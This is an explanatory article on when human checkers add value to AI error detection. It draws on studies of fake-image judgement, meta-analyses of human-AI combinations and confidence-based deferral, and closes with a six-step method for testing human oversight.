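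One fake showed burnt toast served with freshly diced tomatoes. All four models confidently called it real, and GPT-5.1 cited its natural-looking textures and lighting. A participant rejected it because nobody would put burnt food on a plate with good tomatoes, a judgement nearly any adult could make.

However, the people in this study were poor checkers. They wrongly rejected 35.8% of the real photographs, while the models rejected none. The models rarely called anything fake, so a lower threshold for doing so might have caught many of the fakes they missed. Gemini 3 Flash's confidence ratings ranked a fake as more suspicious than a real photograph 81% of the time, compared with 69% for people's ratings. The correlation between people and models was low (0.26 to 0.34), but most fakes had only about one human judgement each, and the noise in single judgements lowers the correlation. Tan,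 Cinar and Benyekhlef therefore show that people and models can make different errors, but not that adding a person would be better than adjusting the model.

Organisations also cannot simply tell a model to make different mistakes from people. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that human and AI forecasting errors are positively correlated. The researchers tried prompts that asked models to correct for human errors, argue against the usual view or use other information. The correlation turned negative in only one of twelve combinations of prompt and task.

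### Why adding a person can make the result worse

A human check can help when people and AI make different mistakes, but people working with AI often fail to take advantage of those differences. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23).

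The outcome depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), and where the AI was better, it did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One experiment used the same set-up for several tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

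Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. The bird and hotel results fit this idea, though they didn't test it directly in their meta-analysis.

Most of those experiments involved older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that allowed a comparison with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, the combination again did worse (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without the most unusual experiments). Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but those experiments may have differed in other ways.

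In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, so they could overrule a correct answer. If a flag from either the person or the AI is enough to hold an output back, the person can't undo the AI's catches and can only do harm by adding false alarms. The two meta-analyses are therefore good evidence against routinely giving people the final decision, but weaker evidence against adding a separate human check.

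People need to make their check separately from the AI's. In a study by Shi and colleagues, people who saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, with reasons, were 20.6% accurate on the items that Sonnet got wrong, compared with 36.7% for people who didn't see them. They were more accurate on the items that Sonnet got right, so overall accuracy was almost the same, but much of the benefit of asking people was lost. The study compared groups and was not a randomised experiment. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) describes the alternative, in which people and AI judge the same case independently and someone combines their judgements afterwards.

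Organisations that can't have both people and an AI check everything can send people only the cases where the AI is unsure. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. An AI fact-checker correctly judged whether a sentence was accurate 87.7% of the time, and a majority of human raters did so 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Giving people just those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when people also saw the AI's search results and quotations without its verdict.

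That method fails when the AI is confidently wrong. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and types of help, and the best rule for each combination scored on average 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times on 39 of the unsafe household tasks that people judged correctly, so a rule based on its consistency never sent those tasks to people. The models that accepted the burnt toast were also confident, so models may often be confident when they make errors that go against common sense.

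### How to test for an edge

An organisation can instead send people the *types* of error that they have been shown to catch and the AI has been shown to miss. This requires a test on its own material:

1. *Choose the error types.* Start from errors that have caused harm or reached customers, and define each type narrowly, such as "an object vanishes while something blocks the view". Gaube and colleagues note that catching errors depends on whether they are detectable, whether the overseer is able to identify them and whether the available interventions work. A type that fails any of these conditions needs a different safeguard.
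2. *Plant known errors with matched controls.* Each flawed output and its control should go through the same editing, or checkers may learn to spot the editing. Record what is wrong and where, as Recchia and colleagues did, so that a flag for the wrong reason doesn't count as a catch.
3. *Measure each checker alone.* People and AI models should judge the same items, and people shouldn't see the AI's verdict first. Give the AI the tools and specific questions it would have in use, and compare hit rates at the same rate of false alarms.
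4. *Measure them together.* Count the errors that both catch, only the AI catches, only the person catches and neither catches. Then run the real workflow, with its usual time pressure and mostly sound outputs, because people may catch less there than they did alone. Test a second AI model and a more suspicious setting of the first one as rivals to the person.
5. *Assign people where they add hits.* For each type, compare the extra catches with the extra false alarms and the cost of both. People may be worth having for vanished objects and not for miscounted ones.
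6. *Repeat the test with each new model.* Use fresh items and keep them private.

Planted errors also avoid the problem of wrong reference answers, since the tester knows which outputs are flawed. But they only measure how well checkers catch the types of error that somebody thought to plant. Experts can find other types by closely examining a small random sample of real outputs.

The hardest part is getting enough cases, because only the errors that the AI misses show what a person adds. If the AI misses 10% of errors, planting 100 errors produces about ten such cases. If people catch six of them, their true hit rate on the AI's misses could plausibly be from about 30% to 80%. To get 50 cases for each type of error, the organisation would need to plant 500 errors of that type, or 2,500 if the next model misses only 2%.

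A study of what people add to an AI check can save human time by running the AI over a large pool of outputs first. People then review the errors the AI missed, mixed with some it caught and with matched outputs that have no errors. The AI should check this smaller set again, because it will have missed some of the errors only by chance, and counting those as blind spots would exaggerate what people add.

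The benefit of giving household robot tasks to people depends on which model they would replace. On the items that Shi and colleagues kept for final testing, people were right 84.7% of the time, Sonnet 78.3% and Gemini 83.6%. Giving people all the tasks of this type would raise accuracy by about six points over Sonnet but only one over Gemini, and the one-point gain could be due to chance.

Human overseers also change with practice. As Jain and colleagues' raters gained experience, search results and quotations stopped helping them, and help that included the AI's verdict made them less accurate. A new round of testing therefore has to measure the overseers again as well as the new model.
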